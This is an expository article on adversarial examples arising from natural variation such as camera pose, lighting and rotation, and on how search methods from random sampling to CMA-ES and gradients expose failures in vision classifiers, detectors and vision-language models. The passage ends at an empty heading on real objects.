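# Adversarial examples from natural variation, and the threat models they imply for vision systems

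## What it means to search natural conditions for a model's errors

An adversarial example is an input that a person or program has chosen because it makes a machine-learning model err. In computer vision, most research on the subject concerns digital tampering, in which a program changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the model's answer. Natural variation can have the same effect. It consists of changes in an image that arise without tampering, such as those caused by the camera's angle, the sun's height, rain, or the background behind an object. Anyone who wants to know how a vision system will fail in use can search through these conditions and keep the ones that cause errors.

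This work often involves two types of vision system, image classifiers and object detectors. An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "teapot", usually with a score between 0 and 1 for every label it has learned. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, so it can also fail by returning no box where a pedestrian stands. Both are usually neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The loss increases as the score for the correct label falls.

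### From pixel changes to scene parameters

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, who also sort attackers by the changes they may make to an input, write down the problem that most work on pixel tampering tries to solve:

δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, f is the model and L is the loss. The change δ is added to x pixel by pixel, and the norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures its size. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and with p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The bound ε keeps the change small, and "argmax" means the δ that makes the loss as large as possible.

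A small enough ε is practical because the altered image surely keeps its label, so nobody has to check it. But the norm is a poor measure of what people see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Few people would notice the shift, yet for most images it is a large change under any of these norms, so a search with a small ε excludes it.

A search over natural conditions replaces the pixel change with scene parameters, the numbers that describe a condition:

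θ* = argmax L(f(R(s, θ)), y), over all θ in Θ

The symbol s stands for the scene, for instance a three-dimensional model of a teapot on a table. The list θ contains the scene parameters, such as a camera angle of 40°, a distance of two metres and a sun 15° above the horizon. R turns the scene and the parameters into an image. In a simulation R is a graphics program, in a physical test it is a real camera, and in the simplest experiments it is a few lines of code that rotate an existing photograph. Θ is the deployment domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and it takes over the role of ε. The limits chosen for Θ determine which errors count as failures. A car maker, for example, learns little from an error at a camera height that no car can reach.

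Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this idea to a rendered teapot. They moved a virtual camera in a full circle around it and recorded the score that several classifiers gave to the label "teapot". A small change of angle took InceptionV3's score from 100% to almost 0%, while people in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every side. This is the same problem as in the formula above, except that Hamdi and Ghanem track the score of the correct class instead of the loss, and so search for low values instead of high ones.

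For detectors, y also depends on θ, because the correct box moves with the object when the camera turns. The renderer therefore has to supply the new box along with the new image.

### Average error and worst-case error

A model can do well on average over a domain and still fail badly somewhere in it. For a single scene, the average error is the probability that the model answers wrongly when θ is drawn at random from a distribution P over Θ. The worst-case error is 1 if any θ in Θ produces a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. Researchers average either number over many scenes.

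The average depends on P, which is usually unknown. Few operators can say how often low sun, a wet road and a dirty lens occur together. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to earlier work, which assumed a uniform or bell-shaped distribution. It instead considers a set of plausible distributions and reports the lowest share of correct answers under any of them. That figure is never higher than the share under any single distribution in the set, and never lower than the worst-case score. It equals the worst-case score if the set includes every distribution, including one that puts all its weight on a single condition. The paper develops the method for pixel disturbances, but this ordering does not depend on pixels, so it should also hold for scene parameters.

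The worst case can be defined using only Θ, without P. Its weakness is that failing at one angle in a million counts the same as failing at half of all angles. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same tension in training, where models trained for the average are accurate but brittle, while models trained against the worst case are robust but overly conservative. It proposes a middle course that tolerates errors on a small proportion of disturbances.

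In recent models, the two measures can differ widely. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, under 133 alterations such as blur, fog, noise and rotation. Depending on the model, between about 65% and 90% of the mild alterations lowered accuracy on MMBench, a test of visual understanding, by no more than one percentage point. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of the MMBench questions correctly on clean images. It lost more than a tenth of that accuracy under only five of the 133 alterations, but the worst of these, a strong resampling of the image, lowered its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points. This figure still understates the formula's worst case because it applies the same alteration to every image, and a search that picks the most harmful alteration for each image can only find more errors.

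### Three ways to look for failures

In random testing, a tester draws conditions from the domain without regard to the model's answers and counts the errors. This estimates the average error and requires very little access to the model, because the tester can collect all the images first and run the model later.

Worst-of-k draws k conditions at random for each scene and keeps the one on which the model performs worst. It needs only black-box access, meaning the tester queries the model k times per scene without knowing how it works. The model's predicted labels are enough to show whether an error exists, but ranking the conditions by how much they degrade its performance also requires scores.

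Directed search uses the results so far to choose which condition to try next. Some versions need only black-box access. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical curve to the existing results and picks the next point where the curve predicts an improvement or is very uncertain. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, report that it typically finds good solutions in 50 to 100 evaluations. They use it for the reverse task of finding the view of an object that is easiest for a model, but the method is the same.

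Other versions of directed search need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. They compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change in θ would raise the loss fastest. The renderer must also be differentiable, so that the calculation can run from the loss back through the image to the camera angle or the lamp. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) uses this method, arguing that sampling the parameter space is slow and takes a lot of computation.

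Testing every combination of values is feasible only for very few parameters. Hamdi and Ghanem point out that a grid with N values for each of n parameters has Nⁿ points. At twenty values per parameter, varying two camera angles takes 400 images, and varying six parameters takes 64 million.

### An early test with rotations and shifts

*A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) was the first large comparison of these methods on natural transformations. It is now old, but its design still serves as a model. The researchers changed ordinary test images only by rotating and shifting them. Each condition had three parameters: a rotation of up to 30° in either direction, and a horizontal and a vertical shift of up to roughly 10% of the image's width. They tested networks of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (tiny photographs in ten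 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many classes).

For each image, they tried one random condition, the worst of ten random conditions, a 200-step gradient search, and a full grid search. In the revised version, the grid had 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations. The table gives the share of all test images that the standard models classified correctly in that version.

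| Conditions tried on each image | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One at random | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of ten | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Full grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The grid's attack success rate, measured only on images that the model initially classified correctly, was about 97% on CIFAR10 and 59% on ImageNet.

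Gradient search did surprisingly badly. Ten random tries beat it on all three datasets, and on CIFAR10 even a single random draw lowered the model's accuracy slightly more. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks with flat stretches between them, so a search that only climbs from its starting point soon gets stuck. Gradients work far more reliably on pixel changes. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine search algorithms for turning a rotated or distorted image back to a typical pose. Consistent with the earlier results, the best overall was random sampling followed by a short gradient search from the most promising samples.

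Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, which might explain some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a black margin around each image, so that nothing fell outside the frame, and with models trained on such images. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. Training against pixel changes did not help much either, and on MNIST the model trained this way fell to 1.20% accuracy under the grid search, far below the undefended model.

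Models have changed since then, and the weakness is smaller but still present. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a shift of one pixel significantly changed the predicted representation of about 40% of test images in the leading models of that year. Their rule for choosing how to crop the image reduced the share of images on which such a shift could fool a model to under 5%, and lowered accuracy by 1%. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning*, asked vision-language models whether two pictures showed the same object after a rotation or a change of scale. The models were nearly perfect on photographs but much weaker on sketches and symbols, especially under rotation. Saxena and colleagues found that turning images upside down lowered the scores of the models they tested by 10.3 points on average.

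### How many tries does it take?

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the conditions in a domain, and a tester draws conditions independently. Each draw misses the failures with probability 0.99, so a hundred draws all miss them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The tester therefore has about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in a hundred draws, and needs roughly 300 draws for a 95% chance.

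The calculation is correct for one scene and independent draws, but not when the 1% is an average over scenes with different failure rates. In an extreme case, one scene in a hundred fails under every condition and the other 99 never fail. The average is still 1%, but a hundred tries per scene find a failure in 1% of scenes instead of 63%.

The figures for rotations fall between these extremes. A single random condition left 60.93% of CIFAR10 images correctly classified. If every image had the same failure rate, only 0.6093¹⁰, or about 0.7%, would stay correct through ten draws, but 20.13% did. On ImageNet the same calculation predicts about 1%, but the actual figure was 47.83%. Many images are classified correctly under almost any rotation within the limits, while others fail under a large share of the grid, so extra draws on the more robust images rarely find an error.

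Failures also cluster within a scene. When Hamdi and Ghanem mapped a classifier's score over camera angle and elevation, they found connected regions of failure, some of them inside areas where the model was otherwise very confident. They call these "traps". Clustering doesn't affect tests that draw conditions at random from the whole domain, but practical tests seldom do this. A car that drives past a parked lorry at sunset records hundreds of frames under nearly the same θ, and the detector may miss the lorry in all of them or in none, so the frames amount to only a few independent tests. Clustering also makes the failure worse, because an error that lasts for two seconds is harder for the rest of the system to compensate for than one in a single frame. Tests with photographed objects can check whether failures on real objects cluster as strongly.

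### When the correct answer changes

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180° becomes a 9. A model that answers "9" is then right, but the loss is large because the search formula still has y fixed at 6. The search maximizes loss, so it will tend towards such cases whenever Θ contains them. An altered image is a valid example only if people still agree that its original label is correct, and a measured error on any other image is not evidence of a flaw in the model.

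Limiting Θ in advance can keep a transformation from changing the correct label. Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30°, which keeps a 6 from looking like a 9. Lindner and colleagues rotated digits through the full circle, and a test like that needs a rule for ambiguous digits. Asking people to judge the images is slower but more general. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image of a bird or a bicycle. An attack counted only if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently gave the other label. This rule requires people to judge every candidate image, which a small pixel bound makes unnecessary.

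Whether a condition is a valid test also depends on the system's job. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the missing label should not count as a classifier error. The car still has to avoid the pedestrian, so the condition belongs in a test of the whole vehicle but not in a test of the classifier.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the population of images from which a model's training set came. Errors on images from this population show up on any test set. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for an ordinary image that the model gets wrong. It works against every model whose test error is above zero.

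Many natural failures lie outside that distribution. People mostly photograph things upright and in good light, a habit that Singhal and colleagues call photographer's bias. They show that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misclassifies objects seen from uncommon viewpoints, and that SAM, a model that traces the outlines of objects, makes mistakes on objects that lie sideways. Lindner and colleagues report that the classifier ResNet50 was right 48.0% of the time on a benchmark of ImageNet objects that had been rotated and placed on new backgrounds. When a program first turned each image towards a more typical pose, ResNet50 reached 60.7% without retraining, so the unfamiliar pose accounted for at least 12.7 percentage points of the error.

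Models trained on randomly rotated and shifted images still fail on some rotations and shifts, so unfamiliarity does not fully explain their errors. Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts from the test range to the training images. On CIFAR10, accuracy under one random condition rose from 60.93% to 90.92%, close to the figure for untouched images, but accuracy under the grid search was still only 58.90%. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid search barely rose, from 31.42% to 32.90%, and accuracy on untouched images fell by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random conditions for each image, a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, raised accuracy under the grid search to 69.17% on CIFAR10 and 52.76% on ImageNet, with no loss on untouched images for the ImageNet model.

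## Searches over rendered objects

In a simulated test, a graphics program called a renderer draws each object from a mesh, a surface made of thousands of small triangles, covered with an image called a texture that adds colour and detail. The rest of the scene is defined by numerical settings for the camera and lights, so a tester can set every condition exactly, change one while holding the rest fixed, and recreate any failure later from a short list of numbers. The correct label is also certain, because changing the viewing angle doesn't change which object the mesh represents.

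Photographs offer much less control than renderings. Buses in a photo collection are mostly upright on roads in daylight, so when a model misclassifies a bus lying in a ditch, the cause could be the angle, the grass or the light. Rendering makes the label certain, but the object can still be unrecognizable, as when a distant bus labeled "school bus" covers only twelve pixels.

### Random poses of thirty objects

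Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known search of this kind in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 most realistic, including 20 vehicles and 10 other objects ranging from a traffic light to a German shepherd. Their main classifier, Inception-v3, labels 77.45% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. It was right 83.23% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object, so the renders were about as easy for it as photographs. In the main experiments, each object appeared against plain grey, which kept the classifier from guessing the label from the background.

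Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three set its position (horizontal, vertical and depth), and three set its rotation. Yaw turns a car left or right, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tilts it onto its side. Alcorn and colleagues allowed every rotation, and every position that kept the object's centre in the frame, over a depth range of 28 units. They sampled a million random poses per object at each of three brightness levels. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of the images correctly. Its accuracy was lowest for the jeep, at 0.29%, and highest for the umbrella, at 49.88%.

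The error rate of about 97% depends heavily on the choice of domain. Fire engines are rarely upside down on real roads, and Alcorn and colleagues themselves say that assigning a class to an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task. Distance also matters. The ordinary views put the object 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera, whereas at least 70% of the random poses must have put it more than 8 units away, where it looks small. But size alone can't explain the failures, because the model erred on only 4% or 5% of the images when the researchers ran the same random search on three footballs. A football looks much the same after any rotation, so most of the difficulty with the other objects probably comes from rotation.

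A second experiment gives more information about small changes. For each object, the researchers took 100 poses that the model had classified correctly and resampled one of the six pose parameters 100 times, keeping the other five fixed. The table gives the median results.

| Number redrawn | Share of new poses misread | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
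| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's apparent area |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |

The right-hand column gives the smallest harmful change among 100 random draws, so a search for the minimum might find smaller ones. A sloping road or a badly mounted camera can easily produce a rotation of 8°. However, many of the starting poses were already unusual, and if a model barely recognises a tilted bus, a small further change can make it fail.

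### Random search against gradients

Alcorn and colleagues also compared three ways of finding poses that give an object a chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often. Each method started from the best of 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 depths, and ran for 100 steps.

Random search reached the target in 78% of trials for the median pair of object and target. Gradient descent with finite differences reached it in 92%. This method needs no access to the inside of the renderer or the model. It nudges one pose number w slightly up and slightly down, renders both versions, and estimates the slope of the loss L from the difference:

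∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001

The researchers stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, which made nine numbers in all. Each step took 18 renders, two per number, so a hundred steps took about 1,800, compared with about 100 for the random search. Some of the advantage over random search may come from the extra computation.

The result still differs from that of Engstrom and colleagues, who found that ten random tries worked better than a gradient search on rotated photographs. One likely reason is that starting from the best of 300 random poses avoids most of the flat stretches where a gradient search gets stuck. The best search in the comparison by Lindner and colleagues also began with random sampling.

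The third method used a differentiable renderer and reached the target in only 32% of trials. An ordinary renderer assigns each pixel to the triangle that covers it. When the object moves slightly, that assignment either stays the same or changes abruptly, so the colour has no useful gradient at the triangle's edge. A differentiable renderer provides one by blending the colours gradually across the edge, but in this experiment the resulting gradients were noisy. The two renderers also differed in lighting and mesh detail, so the 32% is not strictly comparable with the other figures. The result does show that an exact formula for the gradient of an approximate image can be less useful than a crude estimate from good images.

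### Transfer to other models

To test transfer, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misread with a score of at least 0.9 and showed them to other classifiers. For the median object, AlexNet misread 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misread 99.4%. These figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. AlexNet also misread 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so it would have failed on almost all of the selected poses even if its errors were unrelated to Inception-v3's.

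The test on YOLOv3 is more informative. This object detector was trained on a different set of photographs, MS COCO, and recognised 13 of the objects well in ordinary views. It was correct on 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, but on only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Many poses are therefore hard for both models, despite their different designs and training sets. The effect varied widely between objects. YOLOv3 recognised the umbrella in 67% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, and the school bus in 0.3%.

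A shared gap in the training photographs would explain this. The researchers compared failing poses of several objects with the roughly 1,300 training photographs in each object's class and found none that looked similar. This fits the photographer's bias that Singhal and colleagues describe.

### An attempt to train the problem away

If missing poses cause the errors, adding them to the training set should help. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 failing renders of each of their 30 objects. On new random poses of those objects, the median error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, such as a different model of a vehicle the network had trained on, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

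The network had evidently learned to recognise 30 particular meshes. With a single mesh per class, it could rely on a distinctive patch of paint and ignore the shape. It could also rely on the grey background, which every failing render had and the ImageNet photographs did not. The experiment also put the failing renders into 30 new classes, so the network had no reason to connect a strange view of a bus with ordinary photographs of buses. (The evaluation accepted either label as correct.) The result therefore shows that failures from one object per class do not teach a network about the class. The researchers could not test the effect of many objects per class because no large public collection of realistic meshes existed at the time. Later methods reduce that shortage by reconstructing objects from photographs. They include ViewFool, which finds bad viewpoints, and VIAT, which trains networks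 against them.

### Can people read these poses?

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people still recognise objects in such poses. They rendered 51 objects, both upright and rotated. People and models saw the same images and chose between two names for each, so guessing would give 50%. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects and took about two seconds on average. Five vision networks averaged 67.1% on the same rotated images, compared with 99.6% on the upright ones.

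The researchers deliberately included poses that another network, EfficientNet, misclassified, which biases the comparison against networks. But on the rotated poses that EfficientNet classified correctly, the best of the five networks reached only 82% accuracy, while people were almost perfect. Choosing between two names is easier than naming an object unaided, and the test did not include the tiny, distant objects from the earlier search. Within those limits, the test confirms that rotation alone seldom makes an object unrecognisable to a person who has time to look. When the image appeared for only 40 milliseconds, people's accuracy on rotated objects dropped to 69.8%.

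Newer and larger models are generally much better at recognizing objects in unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects rotated about one axis at a time. Accuracy dropped by 29.5% on average compared with nearly upright views, but by only 14.5% for the best network, which was trained on 300 million images. In the test by Ollikka and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 84.8% on the rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7%, close to the human figure, which shows that neural networks can handle unusual poses. Claude 3 Opus reached only 45.8%, so not every large model of that year had this ability.

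Combining changes makes the task even harder. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes and also changed their size, the networks lost between 24.5% and 78.2% of accuracy relative to ordinary views. For most networks, the chance of a correct answer was close to the product of the chances under each change alone. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time under rotation and 75% of the time under rescaling would be right about 60% of the time under both. Tests that vary one condition at a time will therefore miss many failures.

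### CMA-Search: looking for failures inside the training range

The failures described so far involve poses that are rare in the training photographs. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) asked whether models still fail when the training set covers every condition in the test. Nobody can answer this with photographs from the internet, because nobody knows their exact distribution. So the researchers rendered about 0.5 million training images of objects from 11 categories of ShapeNet, a public library of meshes, using 1,000 random combinations of camera and light for each object. All the objects had the same plain surface and background, so a model could not use colour or context as a clue.

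Ten numbers describe the camera in these scenes. They give its position, the point it looks at, which way is up, and how wide its view is. Each scene has between one and four lamps, and each lamp adds 11 numbers for its position, aim, size and colour. The researchers fixed the range of every number in advance. The camera, for example, was always between 0.5 and 8 units from the object, in any direction and at any tilt. They then trained seven networks on the images and attacked them with a method they call CMA-Search:

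1. Draw a new camera and light setting at random from the training ranges, render it, and keep it if the network labels it correctly.
2. Draw a batch of settings from a bell-shaped cloud centred on that starting point. A camera search changes only the camera numbers, and a light search changes only the lamps.
3. Render the batch and classify every image. If the network misreads one, stop and record how far its setting is from the starting point.
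4. Otherwise, rank the batch by the network's score. Move the centre of the cloud towards the settings with the lowest scores, and stretch the cloud in the directions that lowered them.
5. Repeat for up to 15 rounds, always staying inside the training ranges.

The algorithm that moves and stretches the cloud is a standard one, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). The covariance matrix is a table of numbers describing the cloud's width in each direction. CMA-ES uses only the network's labels and scores, so black-box access is enough. Madan and colleagues chose it because gradient descent through a differentiable renderer was poor at finding errors with so few parameters.

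The next table shows the results. Accuracy is how often each network correctly labelled new random images of meshes it had seen in training. The mean changes are percentages of the parameters' range.

| Network | Accuracy | Camera search: success rate | Mean camera change | Light search: success rate | Mean light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
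| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

For ResNet18, the search turned 71% of correctly labelled images into errors with a mean camera change of 1.83%, and 42% with a mean lighting change of 6.52%. Each success rate comes from ten repeats with 20 starting images each, so the statistical uncertainty is roughly three percentage points either way. The top two networks in the table are designed to resist sideways shifts of the picture. This helped somewhat, but moving a camera in three dimensions also changes the object's visible outline, and the search still succeeded on about half of their images.

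### How surprising are errors near a weak model's correct answers?

These networks were not very accurate even without a search. ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of random images from its own training distribution. Among ten such images drawn independently, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. CMA-Search examines up to 15 batches per starting image, so the number of tries alone makes a 71% success rate unsurprising.

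The table supports this objection. The networks' ranking by accuracy is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by the camera search's success rate. The most accurate network has the lowest rate, at 45%, and the three networks below 65% accuracy all have rates around 85%. Much of the success rate probably just reflects how often each network errs. A model with 99% accuracy over the same domain might have far fewer errors close to its correct answers, but the experiment includes no such model for images.

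The short distances are harder to dismiss. Ten independent draws would come from all over the domain, whereas CMA-Search found its errors after moving the camera by about 2% of its range. If the errors of a 75%-accurate network filled one solid region, most correct images would be far from it. For example, if a single camera setting ran from 0 to 100 and the network failed on everything above 75, a correct starting point would be 37.5 away from the nearest failure on average. The mean distance of 1.83 counts only successful searches, but it still suggests that the errors occur in many small pockets scattered among the correct answers. The researchers compared CMA-Search only with gradient descent. Testing it against random draws from the same small neighbourhood, with the same number of renders, would have shown how much the evolution strategy contributed.

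Madan and colleagues also looked for conditions that made errors more common, and found no clear pattern in camera position, tilt, width of view or lighting. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) did find a pattern in classifiers trained on photographs. It tested 20 ImageNet classifiers on objects from 100 classes, using 5,000 rendered images of each mesh that varied in nine parameters of the camera, light and background. In every classifier, camera distance and camera elevation were among the three parameters that best predicted how close the model was to an error. Lighting mattered less. The difference makes sense because photographers favour certain distances and heights, while Madan and colleagues trained their networks evenly on all conditions, which seems to remove the systematic weak spots but leave scattered ones.

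Galella and colleagues also ran CMA-ES in the opposite direction, to find settings in which a classifier recognised each object. They succeeded for all 2,618 meshes in their collection, although five long objects, such as a bullet train, needed a closer camera than the usual range allowed. This check guards against blaming a classifier for errors caused by a badly made mesh. Other rendered tests could include it with little compute, since the search typically needed only seven rounds with the classifier ViT-B/16.

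### The ground-truth boundary theory

Madan and colleagues see their results as support for a general explanation of adversarial examples, which they call the ground-truth boundary theory. The ground-truth boundary separates inputs that really belong to different classes. The theory holds that in spaces with many dimensions, most points lie close to this boundary. A trained network's boundary can never match the true one perfectly, and even a slight mismatch will leave many correctly classified points close to an error.

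The share of a class that lies near its edge can depend on the number of dimensions. Suppose a class fills a cube, and a point counts as "near the edge" if at least one of its coordinates is within 1% of either end of its range. Each coordinate of a random point has a 0.98 probability of falling outside these margins, so in six dimensions 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of the points are near the edge. The share is 87% in 100 dimensions and practically 100% in the thousands of dimensions of a typical image.

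The researchers first tested the theory on artificial data of this sort. Each data point was a list of random numbers, between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. A simple rule separates the classes perfectly, and the small networks reached over 99% accuracy on new points. CMA-Search still found an error near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Robustness required nearly 100 times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions ten million points were not enough.

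Retraining on the failures did not help here either. The researchers added 20,000 of the errors they had found to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions, and the search still found an error every time. They point out that these errors came from within the training distribution, so adding them did little more than make the training set slightly larger. The experiment used lists of numbers, not images, so it does not show that retraining would fail on rendered objects. The result also differs from that of retraining AlexNet, which fixed the errors on objects in the training set but not on new ones.

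Madan and colleagues plotted flat slices through the artificial data to find where the errors were. The errors formed one continuous band next to the edge of the class, as the theory predicts. If the network had learned a ragged function, they would have appeared as isolated spikes throughout the class. However, at the sizes where networks began to resist the search, retraining a robust network on the same data from a different random starting state raised the search's success rate to 99%. The position of the true boundary can't explain that difference.

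The case is weaker still for images, because the researchers could not draw the same plots for rendered objects, where the line between, say, a car and a bus is hard to define. The evidence from images therefore shows only that nearby errors exist, which an irregular learned function would also produce. When the search moves only the camera, no setting crosses a true boundary, because a car remains a car from every angle. The theory could still apply in the space of images, where a car and a bus seen end-on may look alike, or in a space that includes the objects' shapes. But it doesn't directly explain why one view of a car fails and its neighbour succeeds, and the scattered pockets of error look at least as much like the result of an irregular learned function.

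### What dimension alone can explain

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculate the effect of dimension in a simple case. They start with an image that a model labels correctly and add Gaussian noise, shifting each of its n pixel values by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The model mislabels a share μ of these noisy images. They also assume that the model is linear, so it mislabels every image on the far side of a flat surface at distance d from the original.

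Only the part of the noise that points straight at the surface can cause an error. In any single direction, Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. An error occurs when this part exceeds d, and that has probability 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. Setting this equal to μ and solving for d gives the distance to the nearest error:

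d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 2.3σ away. The formula does not include the number of pixels, but the length of the noise depends on it and is typically about σ√n, because many small independent shifts add up. A common input for ImageNet classifiers has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The square root is 388, so a typical noise vector is about 388σ long. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy image, even though 99% of noisy images are classified correctly. A search over pixels can find the direction of that error, while random noise almost never points along it.

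Real networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the networks' nearest errors were at about the distances predicted by the formula for linear models. In one ImageNet example, the model classified 0.1% of noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted an error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189, while the noise had a typical length of about 31. They conclude that if a model makes some errors in noise, small adversarial pixel changes need no special explanation.

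The same calculation gives a very different result for a viewpoint. The table below keeps the 1% error rate and changes only the number of dimensions.

| Space | Dimensions | Distance to nearest error | Typical length of a random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pose parameters | 6 | 2.3σ | 2.4σ |
| Ten camera parameters | 10 | 2.3σ | 3.2σ |
| Pixels of an ImageNet input | 150,528 | 2.3σ | 388σ |

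In six dimensions, the nearest error is about as far away as a typical random change, so a directed search gains almost nothing in distance over a random one. Dimension alone therefore does not explain why pose failures occur so close to correct views. Real pose parameters do not follow a bell curve, and comparing angles with distances requires choosing a scale, but no reasonable choice would make six dimensions behave like thousands.

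There must be other causes. One is a high error rate. At an error rate of 25%, the same formula puts the nearest error at 0.67σ instead of 2.3σ, and Alcorn and colleagues found that most random poses of their objects failed. The other is the shape of the region where the model fails. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for a given error rate below one half, the median distance from a noisy point to the nearest error is greatest when the errors fill one side of a flat surface. Any other arrangement brings errors closer to a typical point, and many small pockets bring them much closer. Hamdi and Ghanem's "traps", small regions of failure inside areas of confidence, are an example of such pockets.

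The calculation also matters for defence. If high dimensionality caused pose failures, removing them would require an error rate close to zero. If they come mainly from views missing from the training data and an uneven fit, more varied data could remove many of them. The progress from Inception-v3 to Gemini suggests that this has happened to some extent.

### Tools for testing whole scenes

Early studies each built their own rendering code. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) released *3DB*, a shared library for testing vision models in photorealistic simulation. It can reproduce many of the earlier robustness analyses and combine them, for instance to test whether an odd pose causes more errors against an odd background. Differentiable rendering remains less common. Galella and colleagues used a renderer without gradients and suggest differentiable rendering as future work that could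 make finding failures more efficient.

Searches now also target models other than classifiers. The simulation framework *LychSim* (2026) includes a search that tests SAM, a model that traces the outlines of objects. It moves the camera over a sphere around an object to find the view where SAM's outline overlaps least with the exact outline provided by the simulator.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) applies the method to cameras inside cars. A program renders a cabin with a driver, luggage, a child seat and other objects, and asks a vision-language model a fixed list of questions, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. A genetic algorithm then keeps the scenes that produced the worst answers, changes or recombines their features, and tests the new scenes. It also rewards scenes that differ from earlier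 ones, so that the search does not return the same failure repeatedly.

The search's advantage over random testing depended on how failure was defined. When a single wrong answer counted as a failure, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 60.0% of the search's scenes and 38.2% of random scenes, while GPT-5-Chat failed on 88.2% and 71.7%. When failure required a weighted score of 0.8 or less out of 1, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 15.2% of the search's scenes and 1.5% of random ones, a tenfold difference. Directed search is therefore most useful for finding rare failures, since random testing already finds the common ones.

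### From renders to real objects

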